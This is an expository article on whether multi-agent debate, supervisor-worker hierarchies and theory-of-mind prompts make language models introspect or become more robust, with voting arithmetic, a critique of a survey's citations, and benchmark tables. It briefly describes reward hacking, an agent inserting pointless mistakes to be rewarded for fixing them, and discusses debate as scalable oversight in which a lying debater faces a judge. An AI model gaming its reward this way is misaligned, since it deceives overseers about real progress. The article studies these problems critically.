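# Debate, supervisor hierarchies and theory-of-mind setups as ways to make language models introspect

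## Debate, supervision and theory of mind: the three setups and the claim made for them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It starts from a prompt, which is text supplied by a person or another program. For each next token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and because of it the same model may answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

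Researchers have tried to reduce such errors by having several models work on a question together, and three arrangements are common. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In a supervisor-worker architecture, one agent divides the task, instructs other agents and judges or combines their work. In a theory-of-mind setup, a prompt or an added module makes an agent, before it acts, state what another agent knows, believes or intends. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the human ability to attribute such states to other people. Some researchers expect all three arrangements to make language models introspect and, as a result, become more robust.

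An agent here is one instance of a language model with its own prompt and message history. Two agents may run on the same weights, the numbers fixed in training, and differ only in the text each has received. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also require an agent to act, observe the effects and adapt to the feedback. They separate the model from its harness, the ordinary code that builds prompts, processes answers and keeps track of state. In all three setups, when one agent "reads" another's answer, the harness has copied some text into a prompt, and nothing else has passed between the two agents.

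### One question, three setups

In an invented problem, the price of a £40 ticket rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent. The ticket now costs £39.60, because the rise adds £4 and the cut then removes 10 percent of £44, which is £4.40. The tempting wrong answer is £40.

In a debate, agents A, B and C first answer separately. A and C say £40 because they think the two changes cancel out. B says £39.60 and shows the multiplication. The harness copies each answer into the other two agents' prompts and asks all three to answer again. Each cycle of reading and answering is called a round. Du and colleagues proposed a similar protocol in 2023. If A and C follow B's multiplication, all three finish on £39.60. Self-consistency, which samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common, would return the wrong answer here, £40. But B may instead switch to £40 just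 because the other two agents agree on it, which researchers call conformity.

A supervisor would instead divide the ticket problem between workers. It asks one worker for the price after the rise and receives £44. It asks another to apply the cut, and that worker subtracts 10 percent of the old price and returns £40. The supervisor checks this against the instruction, tells the worker to take the 10 percent from £44, and reports £39.60. Neither worker needs to see the whole problem or reconsiders anything unless the supervisor asks. If the supervisor itself assumes that the rise and the cut cancel out, it accepts the £40, and no other agent can object.

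The theory-of-mind setup makes sense only when two agents hold different information. Suppose A knows about the rise, while its partner B, at the ticket desk, knows the old price of £40 and the 10 percent cut but not the rise. Before A sends anything, its prompt requires it to write down what B does not know. A writes that B is unaware of the rise and would therefore charge £36. So A tells B that the price is now £44, and B calculates £39.60. Without that step, A might have sent a true but unhelpful message such as "remember the discount".

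### The claim, and why it calls for several agents

In their survey *Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) claim that supervisor hierarchies, debates and theory-of-mind frameworks can "emulate human-like introspective behavior" and make language models more robust. Their central term, meta-thinking, is defined as the ability to reflect on, evaluate and regulate one's own thought processes. In practice, this means planning, monitoring and revising a line of reasoning, as distinct from carrying it out. They favour training models with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents adjust their behaviour together in response to rewards. However, researchers can build all three setups without such training, using finished models and a few prompts.

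A language model generates each token from the ones before it and has no built-in step for checking what it has written, so a small early error can grow into a large one. Engineers have several remedies that use only one model. They can have it write out its intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting), ask it to explain and reconsider how it reached its answer (reflective prompting), or train it on its own better outputs (self-distillation). Bilal and colleagues see the same weakness in all of these, which is that the model reviews its own work. They argue that models tend to stay with their first line of thought, even a wrong one, unless explicitly asked to reconsider it, and that training on a model's own outputs may even strengthen an error. Their example is a model that has learned from biased financial data and keeps overestimating the stability of markets because no outside source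 contradicts it. They compare this to an echo chamber and propose using several agents to avoid it.

The financial example supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw from it. The model needs better data, and three copies of it would all overestimate market stability. An additional agent can help only if it brings something the original agent did not have at that moment, such as a lucky sample (as with B's multiplication), a different prompt, information the others have not seen, or different training. A copy of the same model supplies only some of these.

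Bilal and colleagues come close to conceding this in their list of open problems. Agents that train together can converge early on the same poor strategy, and if they all acquire the same flawed pattern of reasoning, most of the benefit disappears. A supervisor that learned from biased data can pass its bias on to every worker through the rewards it gives. Another problem is reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, an agent rewarded for correcting itself could insert pointless mistakes and then fix them, and a researcher who only counted corrections would record this as progress in self-reflection.

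### Introspection and self-checking

Most of the disagreement about the claim is about what "introspective" means. In the strict sense, a model introspects when it reports on its own internal state and the report is accurate because that state caused it. Self-checking means finding and correcting errors in an answer, which may or may not involve introspection.

In the ticket example, B is self-checking if it goes over its working and confirms that 10 percent of £44 is £4.40. Anyone with the working could do the same. If asked why it took 10 percent of £44 and not of £40, B may give the explanation a mathematics teacher would give. That explanation would be mathematically correct, but B might have reached £39.60 another way, for instance by reproducing the answer to a similar problem in its training data. B has introspected only if its reply is true of the process that produced the answer,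 and true because that process shaped the reply. To establish this, an experimenter has to look for privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

By this standard, none of the three setups requires introspection. In a debate, each agent works on text that other agents wrote. A supervisor examines a worker's output from outside, and a theory-of-mind prompt directs an agent's attention to its partner. Introspection could still occur, since a challenged agent might report how confident it is, and that report might track something real inside the model. But improving the answer from £40 to £39.60 does not require introspection, so a rise in correct answers cannot by itself show that a setup made the agents introspect.

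The measurements that Bilal and colleagues recommend for meta-thinking have the same limit. One is error localization accuracy, measured on MR-Ben, a benchmark of 5,975 questions. The model receives a worked solution that a program generated, decides whether it is correct, finds the step with the first error and explains that error. By their account, OpenAI's o1 series scored more than 70 percent and many open-source models less than 45 percent. Another benchmark, MalAlgoQA, tests whether a model can pick the sound rationale behind a correct answer (about 75 percent) and the faulty rationale behind a wrong one (about 45 percent). The models tested date from before 2025, so the scores are out of date. Each of these benchmarks measures how well a model criticises text that someone else supplied, which is a valuable skill but a different one from reporting on its own state. A further test they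 describe plants contradictions in a prompt and records whether the model notices and repairs them. This is closer to self-correction, but the experimenter still supplies the error.

Bilal and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they claim. To "emulate" introspective behaviour is to produce its outward signs, and a debate plainly can do that, since agents write that they have reconsidered, admit mistakes and change their answers. But Bilal and colleagues conclude that multi-agent architectures can "endow LLMs with robust introspective capabilities", which is a much stronger claim that the outward signs do not establish.

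### Four meanings of robustness

"Robust" is just as elastic. In experiments on language models it can refer to at least four abilities:

- Accuracy on hard questions. The agents get the ticket price right, and go on getting it right when the problem has five price changes or a form that they did not meet in training.
- Holding on to correct answers. B has worked out £39.60 and keeps it when two agents insist on £40.
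- Tolerating a faulty agent. One member of the group is broken, badly prompted or simply weak, and the group still returns £39.60.
- Resisting hostile input. Someone writes a message, or plants a sentence in a document that the agents read, with the aim of making them give a wrong or harmful output, and they do not.

These kinds of robustness can conflict. An agent that readily revises its answers will correct more of its initial mistakes, but it will also be easier to talk out of a correct answer. A supervisor that overrides its workers protects the group from a faulty worker but leaves it exposed to the supervisor's own errors. Adding agents also means more messages, any of which could contain hostile text. A finding about one kind of robustness therefore should not count as evidence for another. Bilal and colleagues use "robust" for several of these kinds without distinguishing them. They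 apply it to the solutions that emerge from mutual criticism, and also to the more self-sceptical reasoning of models trained against adversarial questions.

### Debate for the debaters, and debate for a judge

The agents in the ticket example debate to improve their own answer, but other work on debate aims for a judge to reach the right verdict. In that work, two debaters argue before a judge who knows less than they do. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposes debate before a human judge, and Bilal and colleagues take from it the idea that competing perspectives expose hidden errors.

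*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), for example, used reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. It kept two of the four possible answers to each question, the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had most often chosen as the best distractor. Because the stories are fictional, a judge could almost never guess the answer from general knowledge and had to rely on what the debaters said. Each participant judged only one question about any given story, so that they could not use information from one debate to judge another.

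Later experiments keep the gap in knowledge and vary the help the judge receives. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the researchers tell a model judge that it has not read the story, and software marks a quotation as verified only when it matches the story word for word. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), each debater is assigned an answer to defend and aims to win by persuading the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judge also asks both sides follow-up questions and weighs the sources they cite.

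In this kind of debate, one debater defends a wrong answer because the experimenter assigned it. It has no reason to revise its answer, and under the rules it would lose by doing so. The score depends on the judge's accuracy, not on whether either debater has examined its own reasoning. Good results are therefore evidence that debate can help a less informed party supervise a better informed one, but not that it makes the debaters reconsider their own answers. Debate intended to make models reconsider is easily confused with this kind, because both are called debate and in both, models criticise each other's arguments.

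### The three comparative studies

Bilal and colleagues support their claim with a section on comparative studies. None of its three entries matches what the cited authors describe.

For supervisor hierarchies, the survey cites *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025). It describes a supervisor coordinating several workers, each with part of a reasoning problem, and says that experiments on StrategyQA show better coherence and fewer contradictions than a single agent achieves. StrategyQA is a set of 2,780 questions that need several unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Wan and colleagues in fact trained a pair of agents, one that plans and one that solves, and measured their accuracy on seven mathematics test sets and two benchmarks in which a model decides which of two answers is better. An overlooked StrategyQA experiment is unlikely, because the first version of the paper,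 which predates the survey, names the restriction to mathematics and answer-judging as a limitation, and the appendix to a later version repeats that they tested nothing else. They report higher accuracy, including on test sets unlike the training data, so the result bears on robustness in the sense of handling hard questions. They add that the method did not consistently beat the ordinary baseline.

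The entry on debate is based on Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* According to Bilal and colleagues, the study had "defender" and "prosecutor" agents argue with each other, and their logical consistency, scored on a dataset called DebateQA, rose dramatically after several exchanges. Zhang and colleagues describe a different study in their conclusion. They built Agent4Debate, a system of cooperating agents, to take part in competitive debating. They chose 66 classic Chinese debate motions, recruited ten human debaters and collected 200 matches among Agent4Debate, simpler baselines and the humans. Human judges and an automatic judge named Debatrix decided the matches, and the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. Agent4Debate performed at a level comparable to that of the human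 debaters.

That result is about persuading judges, and the conclusion includes no prosecutors, DebateQA score or measure of logical consistency. DebateQA would be an odd way to measure consistency anyway. Elsewhere in the survey, Bilal and colleagues describe it as nearly 3,000 contested questions that test whether a model recognises a controversy and can present more than one side.

The remaining entry compares cooperation with competition. Bilal and colleagues report ablation experiments, which remove or swap one component at a time, in which cooperative training improved self-reflection, competitive training was better at detecting subtle flaws, and periodically switching between the two worked best. Their source is Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Melting Pot is a suite of more than 80 test scenarios,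 on themes such as social dilemmas, reciprocity, resource sharing and the division of tasks, for checking whether agents that have learned to behave well with one another still do so in unfamiliar situations. Leibo and colleagues tested standard multi-agent learning algorithms on it and found weaknesses that performance in training had hidden. The paper's summary doesn't mention language models or self-reflection, and it reports no comparison of cooperative with competitive training.

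The comparative section has no entry for theory of mind. In their introduction, Bilal and colleagues do cite a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues in which language model agents played a cooperative text game and had to infer what their teammates were thinking. Bilal and colleagues say the agents collaborated and could infer others' thoughts and intentions, but this finding, too, concerns reasoning about someone else.

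Because of its mistaken citations, the survey offers no sound comparison in which debate, supervision or a theory-of-mind prompt made language models more introspective. Its claim could still be true, but other experiments would have to determine whether it is.

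## Theoretical reasons why discussion among models should or should not help

Several agents can be more accurate than one even without communicating, because a majority can outvote individual mistakes. Anyone arguing for discussion therefore has to show that discussion adds something beyond a vote.

### Voting and shared errors

Suppose five agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three agents are, which happens with probability 0.683 (0.346 for exactly three, 0.259 for four and 0.078 for all five). If each agent is instead right with probability 0.4, voting lowers accuracy by the same amount, to 0.317. If each is right with probability 0.6 but all five always succeed or fail together, the majority is also right with probability 0.6, so voting doesn't help.

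Having more answer options helps a vote because the wrong votes can split. If each of five agents picks the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2, the most common answer is right about 51 percent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that whenever the right answer is more likely than any other single answer, a vote becomes almost certain to find it as the number of independent agents grows. Their guarantee is loose for small groups. For five agents with accuracy 0.6, one of their formulas gives a lower bound of 0.095 on the probability of a correct majority, while the exact value is 0.683.

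Agents that run on the same weights and receive the same prompt differ only in their random sampling, so their answers to any one question are independent draws from the same distribution. A majority vote among them reduces errors from unlucky sampling, but it makes errors more likely on questions where a misconception in the weights leads most samples to a wrong answer. For example, a model with an average accuracy of 0.6 could score 0.9 on an easy half of the questions and 0.3 on a hard half. A majority vote of five agents would then score 0.991 on the easy half and 0.163 on the hard half, or 0.577 overall, which is worse than a single agent.

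Different models should do better, since they tend to fail on different questions. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied pairs of models that judged whether another model's output contained a mistake. If a perfect arbiter had sided with the right model whenever the two disagreed, a pair would have made 18 to 77 percent fewer errors than its better member. The reduction was larger for models from different companies. A real group has no perfect arbiter, so these figures are an upper limit on how much discussion could reduce errors.

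### Gains and losses in a round

Let *p* be the share of agents that are right. During a round, a fraction *v* of them abandon the right answer, and a fraction *r* of the other agents find it. The next share is

*p*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Suppose a share *p* of the agents is right, and discussion turns a fraction *v* of them wrong and a fraction *r* of the other agents right. The group loses *pv* and gains (1 − *p*)*r*, so the share of right agents rises only if *p* is below *r*/(*r* + *v*). With *v* = 0.069 and *r* = 0.188, that threshold is 0.73. A group that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.634, made up of 0.559 that stay right and 0.075 that switch from wrong to right. A group that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.782, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct.

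*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports such a case on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In a standard debate, 14.85 percent of all answers changed from right to wrong and 6.11 percent from wrong to right. Together with the unchanged answers, this gives *v* = 0.18 and *r* = 0.33. Agents were thus nearly twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to drop a right one, but accuracy still fell from 0.82 to 0.73 because it started above the threshold of 0.65. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) calls *v* the vulnerability rate and reports values as high as 70 percent among small models. At that rate, a group with more than 59 percent right answers would get worse even if every wrong agent switched to the right answer.

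Constant rates are a simplification. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time, but the models differed clearly in how they handled a wrong majority. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that corrections and losses both become rarer after the first few rounds, as the agents converge and minority answers disappear.

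The formula also doesn't show why agents change their answers. Suppose that five independent agents with accuracy 0.6 all adopt the majority's initial answer. Averaged over many questions, *v* is then 0.179 and *r* is 0.475, and the agents' average accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.683 in one round. A majority vote on the initial answers would also score 0.683. To show that discussion helped, an experimenter therefore has to compare its result with that vote. Comparing it with the average single agent would attribute the gain from voting to discussion.

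Agents also tend to change their answers together. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) considers a panel of three agents with a correct initial majority. If each agent independently abandons the right answer with probability α, at least two of them do so with probability 3α² − 2α³, which is only 1.4 percent for α = 0.069. This formula assumes that all three agents start with the right answer. If only two do, one of them switching can be enough to make the majority wrong, and the risk is up to 13 percent. The paper acknowledges that independence is also unrealistic, because one plausible but wrong argument can draw several agents to the same wrong option. Some correct majorities held for a while before the panels lost them, with 18.6 percent of the losses first appearing in round 2 and 22.5 percent in round 3.

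### Why copies of one model converge

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer an explanation of why similar agents settle on the view that most of them already hold. In their model, an agent infers a "latent concept", the idea behind the text, from its prompt and writes its answer from that idea. They assume that the question and the other agents' answers affect what the agent writes only through this idea. The weight an agent gives an idea is then its weight from the question alone, multiplied by one factor for each answer the agent has read. Each factor is the probability of that answer if the idea were correct.

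In the ticket problem, the correct idea is that the cut applies to the new price, and the wrong one is that the two changes cancel out. Suppose the question alone leads an agent to favour the correct idea by odds of 3 to 2. Each bare answer of £40 is twice as likely under the wrong idea, so it halves these odds. Another agent's written multiplication is ten times as likely under the correct idea. After seeing the multiplication and two answers of £40, the agent gives the correct idea a probability of 79 percent, but with five such answers the probability is only 32 percent. A good argument can therefore overcome a small majority but not a large one. This calculation assumes the five answers are independent evidence, although copies of one model may all be repeating the same mistake.

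Estornell and Liu prove three results about this process. When the agents are identical, the probability that a round changes the most likely idea approaches zero as the number of agents grows. As more and more answers express one idea, that idea alone comes to determine what an agent writes next. The agents' expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more of them share a misconception. They define a model as having a misconception when it finds some wrong idea a better fit than the true idea for more than half of the questions that arise from the true idea. They doubt that adding other models would fix this, because different models learn from similar data.

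The first two results describe groups of unlimited size, whereas most debates have between three and ten agents, so the results indicate a tendency but not how soon it appears. Convergence is harmful only when the majority is wrong, but the effect can then be severe. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) looked separately at questions that most agents initially answered wrong. On the economics questions in that group, three debate methods using the small model Qwen3-8B all finished below 10 percent accuracy.

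Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the text that agents receive between rounds. Diversity pruning keeps the answers that differ most from one another, so that ten repetitions of one view do not count ten times. Quality pruning keeps the answers closest in meaning to the question. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in an answer, argues against them and writes a corrected version. Estornell and Liu prove that each change makes a correct outcome more likely, but the proofs use quantities that nobody can calculate in practice. They substitute sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), which work poorly for arithmetic because any two calculations get similar embeddings. Refutation can also fail because a model that shares a misconception may not list it as an error.

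The experiments tested the changes with six agents over ten rounds, using models that are now old. With GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a single agent scored 0.73, ordinary debate 0.74 and debate with all three changes 0.79. With Mistral 7B, a single agent and the modified debate both scored 0.66, and ordinary debate scored 0.65. The refutation step prompts each debater several extra times, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

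### When the average belief cannot rise

Choi and colleagues derive a stricter result from a simpler model of belief: on average, debate does not change an agent's belief in the right answer. For example, suppose each of five identical agents has an urn representing its belief, with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is 0.6, and it gives that answer with the same probability. After everyone has answered, each agent adds one ball to its urn for every answer it has seen, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the average new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), which is still 0.6. Belief rises to 0.7 if four agents happen to be right and drops to 0.5 if only two are, but these changes cancel out over many debates.

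A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if it equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. In the earlier formula, this means that expected gains equal expected losses. The condition holds when identical agents all read one another. It can fail when agents differ, or when they are arranged in a line, so that those at the ends read fewer answers than the one in the middle. The pooled belief of a mixed group is still a martingale if all agents read one another and all urns hold the same number of balls.

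Discussion can make a vote less accurate even though the average stays constant. After the first round, all five urns in the example have the same contents, so the agents lean towards the right answer or away from it together. A vote before the discussion is right with probability 0.683, and a vote after one round is right with probability 0.667. Real agents also lose independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were worth barely more than one independent voter after twelve rounds of debate.

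In the urn model, a wrong answer has as much influence as a right one. Answers enter the urn as votes without reasons, so no agent can check whether a multiplication is correct. For debate to succeed, right answers must have more influence than wrong ones. If every right answer added two balls and every wrong answer one, the expected belief would rise from 0.6 to about 0.68 in a single round.

Choi and colleagues try to create such a bias. In one version, software uses the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. This shows how much such a bias could help, but it only works when the answer is already known. Their practical versions favour the majority's answer instead, which can protect a correct majority but works against a lone agent that is right. In their experiments, as in their theory, most of the benefit of debate comes from voting.

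### Refuting a false claim

Discussion might give right answers more influence if answers are easier to check than to find. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty should be the winning strategy even when the judge knows less than the debaters.

They illustrate it with counting primes. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes up to a million. Bob asks her for separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two add up to her total, at least one must be false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then has to split that figure, and so on. After about 20 halvings, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some additions and one easy test, without having to count the primes.

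The full justification for an answer may be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only the branch that the debaters consider most vulnerable. Irving and colleagues express this through complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge limited to quick calculations can solve problems in the class P alone, and problems in NP if an agent proposes solutions for it to check. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. They present this as an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) weakens that assumption and describes protocols in which the honest side has the advantage even with limited computing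 time.

The argument depends on several conditions. The judge must be able to settle the last small point and must not simply prefer what it already believed. The debaters must play close to their best, and they need roughly equal ability, because otherwise the stronger one may tell lies that its opponent cannot expose. They must be able to narrow the dispute to a single point, which is difficult when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. A liar must also commit to one story. Irving and colleagues showed the effect of this last condition with a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge identified 59.4 percent of digits from random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, it identified 88.9 percent if the liar had named its false digit in advance, but 74.4 percent if it had not.

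Competing for a judge's approval can also discourage debaters from being informative. Chen and colleagues point out that if the judge expects empty rhetoric and ignores it, neither debater gains anything by being informative, so both may continue with empty rhetoric and, in the worst case, the judge learns nothing. They also show that agents who aim for consensus discard disagreements that could have changed the decision. They recommend a collaborative protocol, in which agents supply evidence that the other side has missed, and prove that it is at least as good as both alternatives. But their definitions use the worst stable outcome for competition and the best for consensus and collaboration, so the ranking partly follows from the definitions. The proof also assumes that agents want to provide true information, which a prompt can request but not guarantee.

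When agents debate to improve their own answers, each has to act as the judge. An agent that believes the ticket costs £40 may fail to find the correct method but still recognise it in another agent's working. Such checking would raise *r* and lower *v*, which would break the symmetry of the urn. It requires agents to examine the reasons for each answer instead of counting how many agents gave it. They must also be able to recognise the error, which is doubtful when the whole group shares it.

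### One supervisor, many workers

The argument for a supervisor-worker architecture, which does not depend on persuasion, is that separating planning from execution gives each worker a short prompt containing one step, and an arithmetic error leaves the plan intact. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to a similar idea called factored cognition, in which a person divides a hard task into parts small enough to solve in a manageable time. Choosing the parts is difficult, as Irving and colleagues point out about amplification, a method in which one module asks subquestions, another answers them and a third checks and combines the answers. For example, a debater can challenge a proposed holiday destination just by naming a better one, while a system of subquestions has to work through all the candidates.

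The other attraction of a supervisor hierarchy is that one model checks all the work. If a task has three steps and a worker gets each one right with probability 0.9, all three are right with probability 0.729 when nobody checks them. If a supervisor spots 80 percent of the wrong steps and sends each back for one more attempt, the probability rises to 0.918, provided that the supervisor never rejects correct work. The benefit is smaller when the supervisor and workers share weights, because the supervisor may find the same mistakes plausible as the workers do. If it spots only 20 percent of the wrong steps, the probability is 0.774.

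These figures hold only if the plan is correct. If the plan is right 90 percent of the time and a wrong plan always leads to a wrong answer, the system's accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent, even with perfect workers. A vote among five agents can still produce the right answer when one agent is bad, but a hierarchy has no such protection against a bad supervisor.

### Anticipating what a partner lacks

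In the model that Chen and colleagues use, debate can improve a judge's decision only if the messages carry information about the answer that the judge did not already have. The same applies to any partner. This is the argument for theory-of-mind setups, because an agent can select the facts worth sending if it has considered what information its partner lacks.

A theory-of-mind step should help most when agents hold different information and cannot send all of it. In an ordinary debate, every agent reads the same question, so no facts are missing. The step could still help an agent guess another's mistake, such as thinking that two price changes cancel out, and answer it directly.

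However, the guess may be wrong. In the ticket-desk example, if A wrongly assumes that B knows about the price rise, A won't mention it and B will charge the wrong price. An instruction to pass on every relevant fact would have avoided the error without A having to model B. If two agents have the same weights, one might predict the other by considering what it would do itself. But the prediction is reliable only if the agent can set aside the facts in its own prompt that its partner hasn't seen.

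## Benchmark experiments on debate

Researchers usually test whether discussion helps in practice by running a debate and an alternative method on the same questions and comparing their scores. The result depends heavily on which alternative they choose.

### The original debate experiments

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the debate protocol that many later experiments use as their standard. They ran it mainly with three agents and two rounds. All the agents were copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, so the scores are now of historical interest. As in the ticket example, the agents first answer alone, then read one another's answers and update their own. No judge picks a winner, because the agents are supposed to converge on one answer, and they almost always did.

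In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Two agents have to work out the total number of gems. The first answers 225 and the second 595. After reading the second agent's working, the first corrects the number of rubies to 140 but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. It then reads the second agent's answer again and changes its answer to 595, which is correct.

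Du and colleagues tested debate on six benchmarks against up to three alternatives: a single answer, reflection (the model criticises and revises its own answer) and a majority vote of three agents.

| Benchmark | One answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
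| Quality of a chess move (engine score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Facts in biographies of computer scientists (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legality of a chess move (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate had the best score on all six tasks, but only three of the comparisons include a vote. Du and colleagues left it out of the others because the agents' responses were hard to compare. That is true of biographies but not of MMLU, where every answer is one of four letters. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by four questions out of 100, which is about the margin of error on each score. The 13-point lead in arithmetic is less likely to be due to chance. In some debates, every agent was wrong at first and the group still finished on the right answer, which a vote on the first answers could not do.

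Du and colleagues found that their agents agreed with each other readily, and that prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) builds disagreement into the protocol. An affirmative agent puts forward a view, a negative agent tries to refute it, and a judge gives the final answer.

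How well the protocol works depends on the model. Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested it with two models from 2024 in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026). On GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, Claude 3.5 scored 44.4 percent with a single answer and 54.2 percent when it filled all three roles. Pixtral gained less than two points. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about photographs of everyday scenes, Pixtral's score fell from 70.3 to 62.2 percent.

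### Comparisons with equal computation

Comparing debate with a single answer makes the improvement from voting look like an effect of discussion. It may do the same for the improvement from revision, because an agent that answers several times might correct itself without reading anyone else's answer.

An equal-computation comparison gives the alternative as many tokens or model calls as the debate, because extra answers can improve accuracy even without debate. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time. Three agents that answer once and then revise twice write nine answers in total. If their debate ends on the right answer 70 percent of the time, it beats a single answer (60 percent) and a majority vote of three independent answers (65 percent), but not a majority vote of nine independent answers (73 percent).

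Debate did poorly in early benchmark comparisons. According to *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Smit and colleagues (2024) found that debate systems did not consistently outperform self-consistency, although some improved after tuning. In *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a single agent with a strong prompt matched the best discussion methods on many reasoning tasks, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit of discussion came from better prompts. Chen and colleagues cite *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) as further evidence for these findings. Choi and colleagues' experiments also support them, since voting accounted for most of the benefit.

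In newer experiments, the measured benefit of debate depended heavily on what it was compared with. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, a single answer scored 52.9 percent, the debate protocol of Du and colleagues 62.1 percent and a majority vote 63.3 percent. Debate therefore appears to add about nine points over a single answer, but it scored about one point below the vote. Results differed widely between models. Debate beat the vote by three points with the smallest model and lost by seven with Qwen2.5-3B.

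### Ten copies of a small model

A vote controls for the number of attempts but not for revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna control for both in *The Cost of Consensus*. They formed teams of ten copies of one model and ran them for three rounds, counting the independent first answers as round 1. They then compared three conditions:

- Debate. Each agent reads the other nine agents' answers, their stated confidence and their reasoning, which the harness cuts to 140 tokens.
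- Self-correction. Each agent receives the same kind of request to revise but sees only its own previous answer.
- Unrelated reasoning. The harness pastes in agents' reasoning about other problems from the benchmark.

In every condition, the ten agents vote at the end, so a difference between conditions cannot come from voting or the number of attempts.

One benchmark, GSM-Hard, consists of school mathematics problems with large, unusual numbers. The other, which they call MMLU-Hard, contains questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on 1,017 GSM-Hard problems and used 100 questions for every other combination of model and benchmark, with three runs each. The table gives accuracy in percent and tokens per problem.

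| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
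| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer. But self-correction did slightly better with less than a third of the tokens, and unrelated reasoning did better still. Almost all the extra tokens in debate came from the prompts, which were five times as long as in self-correction. The Qwen agents wrote about the same amount in both setups.

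Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that reasoning about other problems may help because it contains useful arithmetic steps, so this control is not pure noise. But that reasoning includes nothing about the question being asked, and debate beat the control in only one of the six rows, by 1.3 points.

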